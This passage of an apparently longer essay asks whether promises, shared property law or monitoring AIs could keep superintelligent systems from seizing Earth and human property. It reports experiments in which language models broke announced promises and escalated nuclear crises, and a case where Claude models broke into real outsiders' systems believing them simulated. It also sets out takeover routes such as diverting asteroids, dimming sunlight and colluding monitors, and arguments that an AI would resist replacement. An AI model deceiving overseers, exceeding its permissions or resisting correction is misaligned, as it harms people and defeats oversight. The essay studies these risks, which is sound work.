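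A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models make their own promises. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round they wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted, which produced about 126,000 observations. In groups made up of a single model, the rate of broken promises ranged from zero to 98.6 per cent, depending on the model and the game. Claude broke none in a game where the lowest effort by any player sets everyone's reward, and 61.9 per cent in a game where somebody has to volunteer to give up some reward. In the groups that broke the most promises, more than 90 per cent of the breaches already appeared in the private plans.

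Some broken promises left everybody better off. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Llama mostly announced that it would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. Repetition sometimes reduced promise-breaking. Claude broke every promise in the first round of that game but only 6 per cent in the second, after it had seen the results. This may not carry over to a promise to leave Earth alone, because a system that took Earth would not need a second round.

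When the researchers mixed models from different companies, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. Those differences produced winners and losers in the first round, and the gaps between them lasted all ten rounds. Two AI systems from different developers might likewise need to agree on what counts as a promise before they make any.

The board game Diplomacy is a harsher test, because players negotiate freely, then write their moves in secret, and nothing in the rules enforces a promise. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play it. In preliminary results from eight games per model, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2 per cent. The game rewards a well-timed betrayal and every player knows it, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models would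 behave elsewhere. In another experiment, models playing Turkey had to win over hostile powers, all run by a small model, Mistral Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason or fairness. This is a bad sign for a weaker party that has to judge a stronger one by what it says.

Kenneth Payne's study of nuclear crises, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, is closest to the question of rival powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn a model announced what it intended to do and privately chose what to do. The two matched about 70 per cent of the time overall, and only half the time for Gemini. Claude matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake. Once a crisis had reached nuclear levels, most of its actions went further than it had announced.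 In one game GPT-5.2 was restrained for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign in the 19th, just before the deadline. (The simulation's random accidents turned this into all-out nuclear war.)

If real systems behaved like this, years of respecting people's warehouses and satellites would be poor evidence that they would leave Earth alone. The study cannot show that real systems would behave this way, because it is small and the models were playing leaders in a fictional crisis that one side had to win. Payne also found that the conflict escalated faster when both sides found each other credible, and no model ever made even a minor concession.

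Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner came closest to testing Tennenholtz's idea. They had copies of Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other, telling some copies to cooperate, some to deceive and some just to maximise their score. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative programs and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the score-maximisers took over. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and afterwards relied mainly on what had happened in earlier rounds, so they mostly used reputation, as people would have to. All the games had two players who could see each other's code completely, so they don't show what happens to a third party who can see neither program.

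None of these models was a superintelligence or had territory to gain. But the experiments show that a model's announcements, and even its private written plans, don't reliably predict what it will do when the game changes. Shi and colleagues add that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the action.

Researchers are trying to read that computation directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. People can therefore see some of what a model is computing, but less than FairBot needs. A partial view might support some agreements,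 provided that a system cannot change its behaviour without changing what the tools show.

People can also test a system instead of reading it. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter cheating only if the system cannot tell them from real situations, since it could otherwise behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Some recent models have instead mistaken real situations for simulated ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes cases in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during security exercises. Their instructions said that everything was a simulation, and they discounted the evidence that it was not. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Someone reading these models for an intention to harm outsiders might have found none, because the models believed the systems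 were simulated. A system could break a promise to leave human property alone in the same way, by persuading itself that the property was not real.

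## Human property under a law shared with AI systems

Every promise discussed so far singles people out for protection. Some writers think people would be safer without a special promise, as ordinary owners under the same property law that AI systems use with one another. AI systems that save, trade and invest would want their own property to be secure. If seizing human property would make it less secure, they would have a selfish reason not to do so, whatever they thought of people.

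The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people could live comfortably on their savings among far more capable robots, if the robots kept the peace with them under the law that robots used among themselves. He wrote it after a workshop where most of the experts had agreed that future robots must have the right values. He compared people's position to that of a retiree choosing a country to live in, who wants low prices, some familiar company and protection from thieves, and need not care much what the locals believe.

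### The fear of being next

The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, explains how a law shared with AI systems might protect human property. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law changes this if a very large group commits in advance to side with the victim of any attack by a smaller group. Anyone who wants to rob a minority then has to recruit a majority in secret, and everyone they approach has reason to report them. Even if they succeed, the robbers are left in a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities, and many of them could be in the next minority to be robbed.

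Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 American states don't confiscate the private and state property in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars. They have the votes to change the Constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would start to wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He told Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that Russian industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent after the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations weren't the only cause.

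Suppose people own 10 per cent of all property and ten equally strong AI systems own 9 per cent each. If the systems take the human property and split it equally, each has 10 per cent. But if each then has more than a 10 per cent chance of losing everything in a later seizure, all ten would have done better to leave people alone. More generally, if people can't fight back, the systems lose by taking their property when this raises each system's risk of losing everything by more than the human share of all property. A small human share is therefore easier to protect than a large one, because a smaller expected risk is enough to deter the systems. But if they expect no added risk, even a tiny share is worth taking.

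### Giving AI systems something to lose

AI systems are currently property and own none themselves, so they don't yet have any to fear losing. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* says that if more capable systems had the same legal status, a developer would own an AI's labour and anything it earned, and could switch it off and train a more compliant one if it refused to work.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that attack is the rational choice for both a misaligned AI system and its developer. The developer wants to replace the system, the system wants to avoid replacement, and threats can't deter a system that already expects its owner to switch it off. In the final version, which the Virginia Law Review published in June, they propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations do.

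The proposal relies on ordinary deals between humans and AI systems, such as computing time in return for a vaccine, which are small enough for courts to enforce. It doesn't rely on a contract in which the two sides promise not to destroy each other, because if an AI broke it, no court would be left in which to sue. In the proposal's model, an AI that attacks while people do nothing to stop it gets 5,000 and ends the game, while each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, an AI has gained more than it would have from a successful attack.

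Their calculation leaves out discounting. They write that including it would generally just mean more trades, but it can matter much more than that. If each trade is worth slightly less than the one before, even an endless series has a limited value, equal to 3 divided by the discount rate. At 1 per cent per trade the series is worth 300, and it exceeds 5,000 only if the rate is below 0.06 per cent. A system that made thousands of trades a day could easily meet that condition if it expected people to keep having something to sell.

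Salib and Goldstein think people might still have something to sell after AI systems can do every job better, depending on what the systems are short of. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to stay alive. But people need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to take the power stations and let people starve.

As evidence that trade encourages peace, they cite Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, which have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The people in these cases could all do useful work and could all hurt one another, which may not be true of people and superintelligences. In Assadi's version, the AI systems' fear of one another protects people, even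 if the systems don't want human labour and people live entirely off what they own.

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) puts more weight on honesty. An AI without rights has to hide any aim its owner dislikes. If it could own property, it could say openly that it wanted paperclips, then earn money to buy them. Barnett's *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (2025) separates this kind of legal autonomy from AI welfare, which mostly means protecting AIs from harm. Salib and Goldstein doubt that welfare rights alone would keep the peace. A right not to be switched off burdens people without benefiting them, so an AI would not expect them to respect it for long.

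A commenter on Barnett's 2024 post compared his plan to ending burglary by handing burglars the money. Whatever the law forbids, an AI that would gain by doing it will look for a way to do it undetected. The commenter imagined an AI that could double its wealth if a pandemic killed its human business partners, who are managing their part of a contract badly. Suppose investigators have a 40 per cent chance of catching the AI if it releases a virus, and would then take everything it owns. Its expected wealth is still 1.2 times what it has now, so if it cares only about the average outcome, it releases the virus.

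Barnett expects good laws to make cooperation pay for the vast majority of misaligned systems, though not for one that values theft for its own sake. Rights would help in the way he says, since an AI with property has something to lose, which raises L in the inequality K + pL ≥ G. They don't raise p, the chance that anyone catches and punishes it. (Private deals with early AI systems face the same difficulty once the systems have grown.)

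### Strict rules inside the group, none for outsiders

Filan objected to Assadi that a group can punish theft among its own members and still rob everyone else. Filan suggested that AI systems could protect the property of those who work and exclude anyone who produces nothing. Assadi answered with three grades of AI, A, B and C, of which A is the weakest. If B and C allow the seizure of human property because people are useless, A will notice that newer models may make it useless too, leaving it to live off its savings as people had. Filan replied that engineers may find it much easier to upgrade an AI than a brain, so A might never need to stop working. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies.

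In Portugal, the Inquisition jailed wealthy merchants from families of Jewish converts and took all their assets. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian who writes that foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants, because nobody could recover a loan once the Inquisition had jailed the borrower. The seizures therefore frightened lenders who were in no danger of arrest themselves.

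The United States removed the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s. Georgia distributed much of that land to white citizens by lottery, and white Georgians went on buying and selling farms. Assadi argues that the removal was still a damaging mistake, because other tribes stopped taking American offers seriously and the Indian wars grew worse. But those tribes were also outsiders and could see that they might be next, whereas white landowners could see that they were not at risk.

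The main weakness of the shared-law argument, which *Might law save us from uncaring AI* accepts, is that others may see a robbery as a special case that need not worry them if an obvious and unique boundary separates them from the victims. The boundary between humans and AI systems is extremely obvious. The essay therefore recommends blurring it with many kinds of robot, combinations of robot and human, and trade and friendship between the groups. It also warns against applying different laws to the two groups or letting them use separate legal systems, as foreign nations do.

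Most plans to leave Earth to people would put people and AI systems under different rules. If a treaty gave AI systems space and people one planet, an AI that later took Earth would not cast doubt on anyone's title to Mars. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would also treat the two groups differently, since AI systems could not freely copy or improve themselves, or keep their activities private. There are good reasons for these limits, because an AI that could do all three might soon become too powerful to need trade. But every such exception makes it more normal for a law to apply to one group and not the other.

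The AI systems also have to be strong enough to threaten one another. If three systems have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the available military strength, any two can rob the third, so all three have reason to want a rule against robbery. If one has 60 per cent, it has nothing to fear from the other two and can take what it likes. Assadi accepts that his argument fails against a single dominant system. In January he put the chance of runaway software improvement, which might produce such a system, at 5 to 10 per cent.

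He also accepts that AI systems able to coordinate perfectly would not need property rules, but he doubts that they will coordinate that well, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. His argument depends on AI systems judging one another by past behaviour, so it would not apply to two systems that could read each other's plans.

People's property would probably be safest while AI systems still depended on human courts, registries and banks. An AI that held its wealth through a Delaware company, for example, would endanger its own property if it brought down the courts that protected it. But AI systems could set up faster registries and take their disputes to AI arbitrators. Once they had moved their business there, they could let the human courts collapse without putting their own property at risk. People would therefore need their titles recorded in the new registries in the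 same way as the AI systems' titles, so that cancelling people's titles would cast doubt on the AI systems' own.

A shared legal system is easier to arrange if AI arrives slowly and in many forms, mixed into human firms. Assadi's clearest case of a total expropriation that benefited the people who carried it out is Tasmania, where British settlers suddenly encountered people who shared no legal system with them and, he thinks, had no authorities who could negotiate.

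### Losing property without a breach

People could lose most of what they own even if AI systems never broke the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without any AI planning a takeover. Governments and firms serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. Losing influence over one institution also makes losing it over others more likely, for example when AI-run firms spend their profits on changing the law.

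Taxation shows how this could affect property. Take a farm worth $100,000 that earns $5,000 a year and pays a land tax of 1 per cent, or $1,000. If AI firms want the land for solar panels and its price rises to $10 million, the tax becomes $100,000, which is 20 times what the farm earns. The owner could borrow against the land to pay the tax, but eventually the lender would take the farm. She will probably sell, and she will be rich. After enough sales like hers, AI systems would own the countryside without having violated anyone's property rights. A promise to respect human holdings would therefore do little to keep Earth in human hands. (In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 likewise gets permission before it builds where people live.)

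Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants can have secure property without being able to vote. Few governments tax them into ruin, because governments would lose the benefits of trading with them. People who had nothing to sell would lack that protection if AI systems came to control the government.

*If Anyone Builds It* notes that the East India Company often began its operations in India by making deals with local factions. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Assadi is right that the British never confiscated all Indian property and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, but whoever controls taxation can decide how much property is worth to its owner.

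Withholding votes from AI systems might not prevent this. In *Personhood for digital minds is good*, Harsimony (2026) proposes letting digital minds trade and holding them liable for harm, but not letting them vote yet, partly because one mind could make many copies of itself. Harsimony would probably let them lobby, as corporations do, but acknowledges that this could create more groups seeking favours at the public's expense. If the AI economy outgrew the human one, AI systems would have most of the money for lobbying.

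In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) objects that people discussing AI risk take it for granted that the main goal is to prevent human disempowerment. People who share his doubts distinguish a violent loss of power from a peaceful one, in which human influence shrinks while people grow richer. Many would gladly accept the peaceful kind if it lasted. But once people had lost their influence, they could no longer block a law that made them poorer.

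### Twenty years of doubling

Suppose human assets and an AI economy start at the same size. Human assets then stay fixed, while the AI economy doubles every year. After n years the human share of the total is

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

Suppose humans and AI systems start with equal wealth, and the AI systems' wealth doubles every year while humans' wealth stays the same. The human share of the total falls from a half to about a thousandth after ten years and about a millionth after 20. People still have everything they started with, and if prices haven't changed they are no poorer. But they now have to compete for land, energy and politicians' attention with AI systems that are a million times richer.

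Owning shares in the AI economy changes the result. Suppose people also own 1 per cent of it at the start and reinvest everything they earn. After 20 years they still own 1 per cent, which is now worth about 10,500 times as much as all their fixed assets. If they spend half their returns each year, the value of their stake grows by 50 per cent a year while the economy doubles, so after 20 years they own about 0.003 per cent of it. That smaller stake is still worth 33 times their fixed assets. These are totals for humanity, and anyone who owns no shares gets none of the gains.

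A farmer can physically occupy her land, but a shareholder has only a claim that a company, a registry and a court must agree to honour. If a change in company law let AI managers issue themselves new shares equal to 10 per cent of the existing total every year, a 1 per cent stake would shrink to 0.15 per cent in 20 years. The law could also abolish human shares altogether. If the risk of that were 5 per cent each year, the shares would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving for 20 years, and if it were 20 per cent, they would have about a 1 per cent chance. Shares let people keep up with the AI economy's growth, but only as long as AI systems have a reason to keep enforcing them.

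### The dispute over who should own the galaxies

This year *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which governments agree to delay superintelligence, set off an argument about a similar question. In its epilogue, people hold permanent property rights in space, and a monitoring AI on every probe is supposed to enforce them. An equal division of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies would give each of eight billion people two and a half. But people can trade their claims for assets on Earth, so those who were rich before superintelligence end up owning far more of space. The epilogue presents a permanent underclass, though a rich one by 2026 standards, as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future.

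Critics replied that a galaxy matters more than a mansion because a digital mind can turn energy into computing, and computing into more years of life. The owner of a thousand galaxies might therefore live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Critics also worried that people who expect the distribution of wealth to freeze when superintelligence arrives will take reckless risks to get rich first, and will oppose any safety measure that delays their gains.

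The scenario's supplement on space discusses two ways to reduce that danger, which are making people wait before they can sell their claims and handing out space gradually, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. The epilogue also includes a plan to reserve a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically, which critics thought would be easy to game.

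One critic compared the tradable claims to the vouchers that Russians received when the state sold off its companies in the 1990s. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. To avoid a repeat, the law could forbid people to sell their claims to space, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Another suggestion was to allocate only the space within 1,000 light-years for now and decide on each further shell of 1,000 light-years later. The second shell has seven times the volume of the first, so nearly all of space would remain unallocated. People might copy themselves many times before the next round to claim more, unless the rules counted a person and all their copies as one owner.

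Other readers thought that even a rich underclass would not stay rich, because the wealthiest could pay for laws that took everyone else's property. Some doubt that human property rights would survive superintelligence in any form.

The law could also ban sales to AI firms on Earth. That would stop them from buying the farm, though its owner would still need a tax that didn't rise with what they would have paid. But such a ban would create a kind of property that only humans could own, making the line between humans and AI systems even clearer.

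## Enforcement in space: a monitoring AI on every probe

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.25 light years away. If an AI system there began building a war fleet that it had promised not to build, nobody near the Sun could see it for 4.25 years, and no response could arrive for at least 8.5 years. Spacecraft are slower than light, so a fleet sent in response would take longer. If it left at half the speed of light as soon as the news came, it would arrive 12.75 years after the breach. By then an industry that doubled every year would be nearly 7,000 times as large.

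An attack on Earth, on the other hand, could arrive soon after people first saw it coming. If a fleet left Proxima Centauri at 90 per cent of the speed of light, people would see the launch less than six months before the fleet reached them. At 99 per cent, they would have 16 days' warning.

Distant punishment also deters less. A system that values each year 10 per cent less than the year before would count a loss 8.5 years away at about 41 per cent of its size. It would ignore a threat from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away.

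The supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, suggests in one sentence that every probe sent to colonise another star might have to carry a "nightwatchman". This would be a superintelligence that stops the colony from launching probes to seize what belongs to others. The project files the supplement under "Speculative Analysis". Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, published in August 2026, discusses the idea more fully. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only protects people from violence, theft and broken contracts.

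Forethought, a research group, thinks that any system of justice that relies on punishing wrongdoers across millions of light years will fail. The neighbours of a conquered galaxy would learn of the conquest too late, and would probably strengthen their own defences rather than send an expedition. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months. Light reaches Neptune in about four hours, so by that standard one power could govern all the Sun's planets, but the delay to Proxima Centauri is 17 times the three-month limit.

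### What the monitor would watch and block

The nightwatchman would travel with the probe and keep overwhelming power in any colony the probe founded. It would enforce a short universal code that forbids taking other people's property, destroying the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The code forbids destroying the universe because physics may allow vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle in its path. Damon Binder thinks there is about a 25 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately. Earth's protection would depend on the property rule, which would cover the planet and its sunlight only if the code counted them as belonging to people.

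To enforce the code, the nightwatchman would have to monitor the colony's heavy industry and audit its computer use. It would ensure that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. It would hold back every probe that did not carry a copy of the nightwatchman, so that any colonies founded from this one would be monitored too. It could also limit racing between settlers, who might otherwise burn up whole stars to reach the next ones first. The colony would otherwise govern itself.

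Residents could also ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with people at other stars. In Forethought's example, Earl, who lives on Earth, agrees to spend resources on something that Andy, who lives in Andromeda, values. In return, Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. Earl cannot tell from a distance what Andy's computers are doing, so if Andy cheats, Earl keeps spending resources for over two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could stop Andy on the first day. AI systems that had promised to leave Earth alone could submit to the same kind of inspection, wherever they lived.

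### If one launch escapes

All this has to be ready before the first dangerous launch, because a monitor sent later may never catch up. Suppose a probe leaves for Proxima Centauri at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and a monitor follows a year later at 99 per cent. The monitor arrives about seven months after the probe. If the probe's industry doubles every month, it will have grown more than a hundredfold by then. If both travel at the same speed, the monitor arrives a year late at every star.

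Slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves would be exempt from monitoring. Voyager 1, for example, would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri. Forethought doesn't know how capable a probe must be to pose a danger, and thinks it would be unwise to launch probes first and send monitors later.

A rule requiring a monitoring AI on every probe can tolerate far fewer failures than the limits on chips in *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the AI Futures Project expects governments to be able to find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent could support only a small secret project, but one self-copying probe could found any number of colonies. If inspectors stopped 98.5 per cent of illegal launches, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attempts got through.

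Probe launches should be easier to spot than chips, because accelerating one kilogram to 90 per cent of the speed of light takes as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb releases.

Forethought would also consider postponing expansion until technology is close to its limits, when people would know which dangers the monitors had to guard against. On Ord's figures, a century's delay would put only one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. But a system that waited alone could lose nearly everything to a rival that didn't, so all of them would have to agree to wait, and somebody would have to enforce that agreement before any monitors existed.

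A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposed using the delay for trials inside the solar system. People would get ten times their present resources, see what went wrong, and then get ten times more. The reader estimated that about seven further steps would give them their share of a swarm of collectors around the Sun. They would discover mistakes while messages still took only hours to arrive.

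### Staying faithful for a billion years

Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across every colony and the whole future, to be well below one. It describes millions of star systems in each of billions of galaxies. If there were one monitor in each of a million systems in each of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies, keeping the chance of any failure over a billion years to 1 per cent would require each monitor's chance of failing in a given year to be below about 5 in 10²⁸. Forethought accepts that nobody can build anything so reliable today, but hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software (programs mathematically proven to meet their specification) may eventually make it possible.

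That calculation treats each failure as a separate accident. If every nightwatchman ran the same software, one bug could affect them all, and they would be the strongest power in every colony. Forethought would consider using several designs, but sees that this makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. If each design independently has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, that chance rises from 1 per cent with one design to 9.6 per cent with ten. Ten designs would limit the damage from theft, because nine-tenths of the colonies would probably still have sound monitors, but they would make vacuum decay more likely, since one colony with a flawed monitor could destroy everything.

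It might be better to put three monitoring AIs of different designs on each probe and require two to agree before any of them acted. If their flaws were independent, the chance that two or more designs were flawed would be about 0.03 per cent. But all three might share an error in the rules, and superintelligences running side by side for a million years could collude.

The colony will also change. If the monitoring AI never altered its software, any initial proof of its reliability would still hold, but the residents might eventually become too capable for it to police. If it improved itself, it could stay ahead of them, but it would have to rely on each new version being trustworthy, and Löb's theorem makes that hard to prove in advance. This is a good reason to wait until technology is near its limits, when neither the colony nor its monitor can improve much further.

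### Who writes the rules

The code is harder to write than to enforce. Columbus returned from the Americas in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. *Carving up the future* uses this as a warning about deciding quickly how to share out space. The two kingdoms had no maps of the Americas and did not know that Columbus had found a new continent. They exempted land under Christian rulers, but not the land of the people already living in the Americas, who had no one at the negotiations.

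A code for space could go wrong for people in the same way, so who drafts it and when matters greatly to them. Forethought wants long reflection first, and more knowledge would probably lead to better rules. But people's bargaining position is strongest at the start. After a century of reflection, the AI systems might understand the problem perfectly but no longer need people's permission. People could insist on settling the clause about Earth early and leave the rest of the code for later.

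*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* says the team behind the supplement worries that early bargaining would lead people to compete for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. It also says the team moved its space material out of the main scenario partly because of how readers in Washington might react.

Some rules may need a superintelligence to define them. *AI 2040* would forbid slavery and torture everywhere, and a reader discussing it noted that the supplement expects advanced AI to help work out what those words cover. "Leave Earth alone" is easier to define, using a limit on lost sunlight and a list of protected orbits. Whoever supplies the superintelligence that interprets the list would still have considerable influence over what it means.

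Forethought's first reservation about its own plan is that it could make a bad code permanent. A code that is too broad or too hard to change may prevent moral progress, but someone will find a way around a code that is too narrow or rewrite one that is too easy to change. The nightwatchmen would accept changes from legitimate authorities, perhaps after a universal vote, but Forethought does not say who would vote. Digital minds that can copy themselves could soon outnumber eight billion people, and a majority could then vote to delete the clause about Earth. Making the clause depend on the consent of people on Earth would prevent this, though people might one day regret a clause that kept useful AI systems away.

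Changes to the rules would also reach the colonies at different times. A new rule would take 4.25 years to reach Proxima Centauri and 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the most distant colonies would eventually move too far away for any message to reach them. Every monitor would need a way to recognise a genuine order, and stealing the means of issuing such orders would be a much easier way to take over the colonies than building a fleet.

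To reduce the lock-in, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Forethought says this would not prevent suffering inside a galaxy. It would not protect Earth either, because the stars of the Milky Way will stay together. Earth would lose its monitor while still within reach of billions of nearby star systems.

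Forethought also accepts that surveillance on this scale would make the future worse for people who value privacy or self-government. It would probably oppose the plan unless someone could guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Yudkowsky and Soares, who know of no theorem that would make an AI safe in an unpredictable world, would presumably not expect that guarantee soon.

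### Attacks from above

Forethought wants a monitor in every inhabited star system, including ours. But its detailed sketch starts with probes that leave the solar system, while the AI systems best placed to harm Earth would be the ones that stayed nearby.

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the international relations scholar Daniel Deudney argued that people should not colonise other planets, mine asteroids or build huge structures in space, even once they can. Crawford (2022) lists the dangers that led Deudney to this view in *Brightening the Skies*, including wars over resources, wars between the colonies and Earth, asteroids that someone could turn into weapons, and descendants so altered that they might wipe us out.

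A small push, given early enough, can determine whether an asteroid hits Earth. Changing its velocity by two centimetres a second ten years before it passes Earth moves it by about 6,300 km, roughly Earth's radius. A rocky asteroid 1 km across, arriving at 20 km a second, would release about 75,000 megatons of energy. An AI system that mined asteroids would already have the engines to move them, so an inspector could not tell from the engines alone what they were for.

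Blocking sunlight would be slower, and the system responsible could more easily excuse it by blaming a fault in its collectors and promising to fix it. A 10 per cent cut in sunlight would cool Earth by about 7 °C, roughly the difference between today and the coldest part of the last ice age, and spreading ice would then make it colder.

People already depend on machines in space, but not for survival. *AI takeover using space assets* estimates that losing GPS would cost about $1 billion a day in the United States, and that backups would replace it within hours to weeks.

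People confined to Earth could do little in return. Lifting one kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, compared with less than 3 from the Moon. Anything that falls to Earth from far away hits the atmosphere at 11 km a second or more without using fuel. Launch costs have fallen from about $50,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on the Falcon Heavy, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*. But a missile aimed at collectors near Mercury would take months to arrive, and the system would detect its launch within a quarter of an hour.

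People could attack whatever an AI system still had on Earth more easily than its probes in space. The more completely the system kept a promise to leave, the less people could do to it afterwards. They might be safer if it left something valuable behind, such as a factory it could not easily replace, but it would then have a reason to keep defending part of the planet.

Crawford agrees that an anarchic expansion into space would be dangerous, but thinks better institutions could manage it. He proposes a stronger United Nations or a world space agency, and eventually a federation of planets with limited powers. Deudney doubts that people could overcome anarchy in space when they have failed to do so on Earth, where conditions are far more favourable. Crawford answers that people must solve the problem on Earth anyway to survive, and could then apply the solution in space.

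Both of them have human colonists in mind. A federation can restrain one member because the others are stronger together, but people on one planet would add almost nothing to the strength of a federation of superintelligences. Deudney's advice fits rival AI systems better, and it goes against the bargain in the fictional treaties, which gives those systems the position he thinks nobody should have. He does support using space to check arms control agreements and to defend Earth from asteroids. A treaty could leave people some telescopes and interceptors well beyond low orbit. The telescopes would show whether an asteroid had changed course and perhaps who had moved it, though this equipment would not be enough to win a war.

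### Would anyone act for Earth?

A monitor under human control would have the clearest reason to defend Earth, but it would have to be stronger than every AI system in the solar system. People would need to build it before rival systems became powerful, and if they did, they would hardly need the rivals' promises. The danger would then come from whoever controlled the monitor. Forethought would not trust any present government with one, because tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents.

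*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that the United States and China could together build a monitoring superintelligence, open enough for each to check that the other had hidden nothing in it. The plan assumes that people have already learned to align AI. The monitor would keep the peace on Earth, prevent rival superintelligences, and stop anyone from claiming space too early. The paper compares such claims to an imagined treaty in 1700 in which England gave the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for all of the Milky Way outside Earth. Nobody then could have known what they were signing away, or had the right to sign for later generations. A monitor that blocked early claims would have stopped all three fictional treaties.

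If the two countries could not trust a joint system, each could build its own to watch the other's territory. The author leaves open what would happen if one monitor tried to stop an invasion and the other tried to block the first from interfering. The monitors might agree more readily on protecting Earth's sunlight, since dimming it would ruin harvests in both countries.

AI systems could also build the monitor themselves, as they build Consensus-1 in the fictional treaties. They would want one anyway to guard their borders, and a machine that watches for fleets and large construction projects could also watch for sunshades and diverted asteroids with little extra effort. It would act on its rules, whereas a rival would have to decide whether Earth was worth a war. But the systems would have no reason to include Earth in those rules unless at least one of them cared about people. People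 also couldn't check that the clause protecting Earth was there until somebody broke it.

Without a monitor, Earth's safety would depend on the systems' fear of one another. In *AI 2040*, governments rely on a similar fear, "mutually assured compute destruction", because each can destroy the others' AI hardware. Messages and weapons can cross the solar system quickly enough for such threats to work there. But a system that would fight for its own hardware may not fight for Earth. In the earlier example of systems A and B, peace was worth 100 to each and war 60. If A seized Earth, B would go to war only if protecting Earth, or warning others by fighting, was worth more to it than the 40 it would lose.

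The balance between attack and defence makes this worse. Forethought thinks stars may be easy to defend, which would let AI systems live side by side without much fear. It would also make it hard for neighbours to punish a system that had taken Earth. If attack is easier, the neighbours could punish that system, but it could respond by threatening to drop an asteroid on the people they were trying to help.
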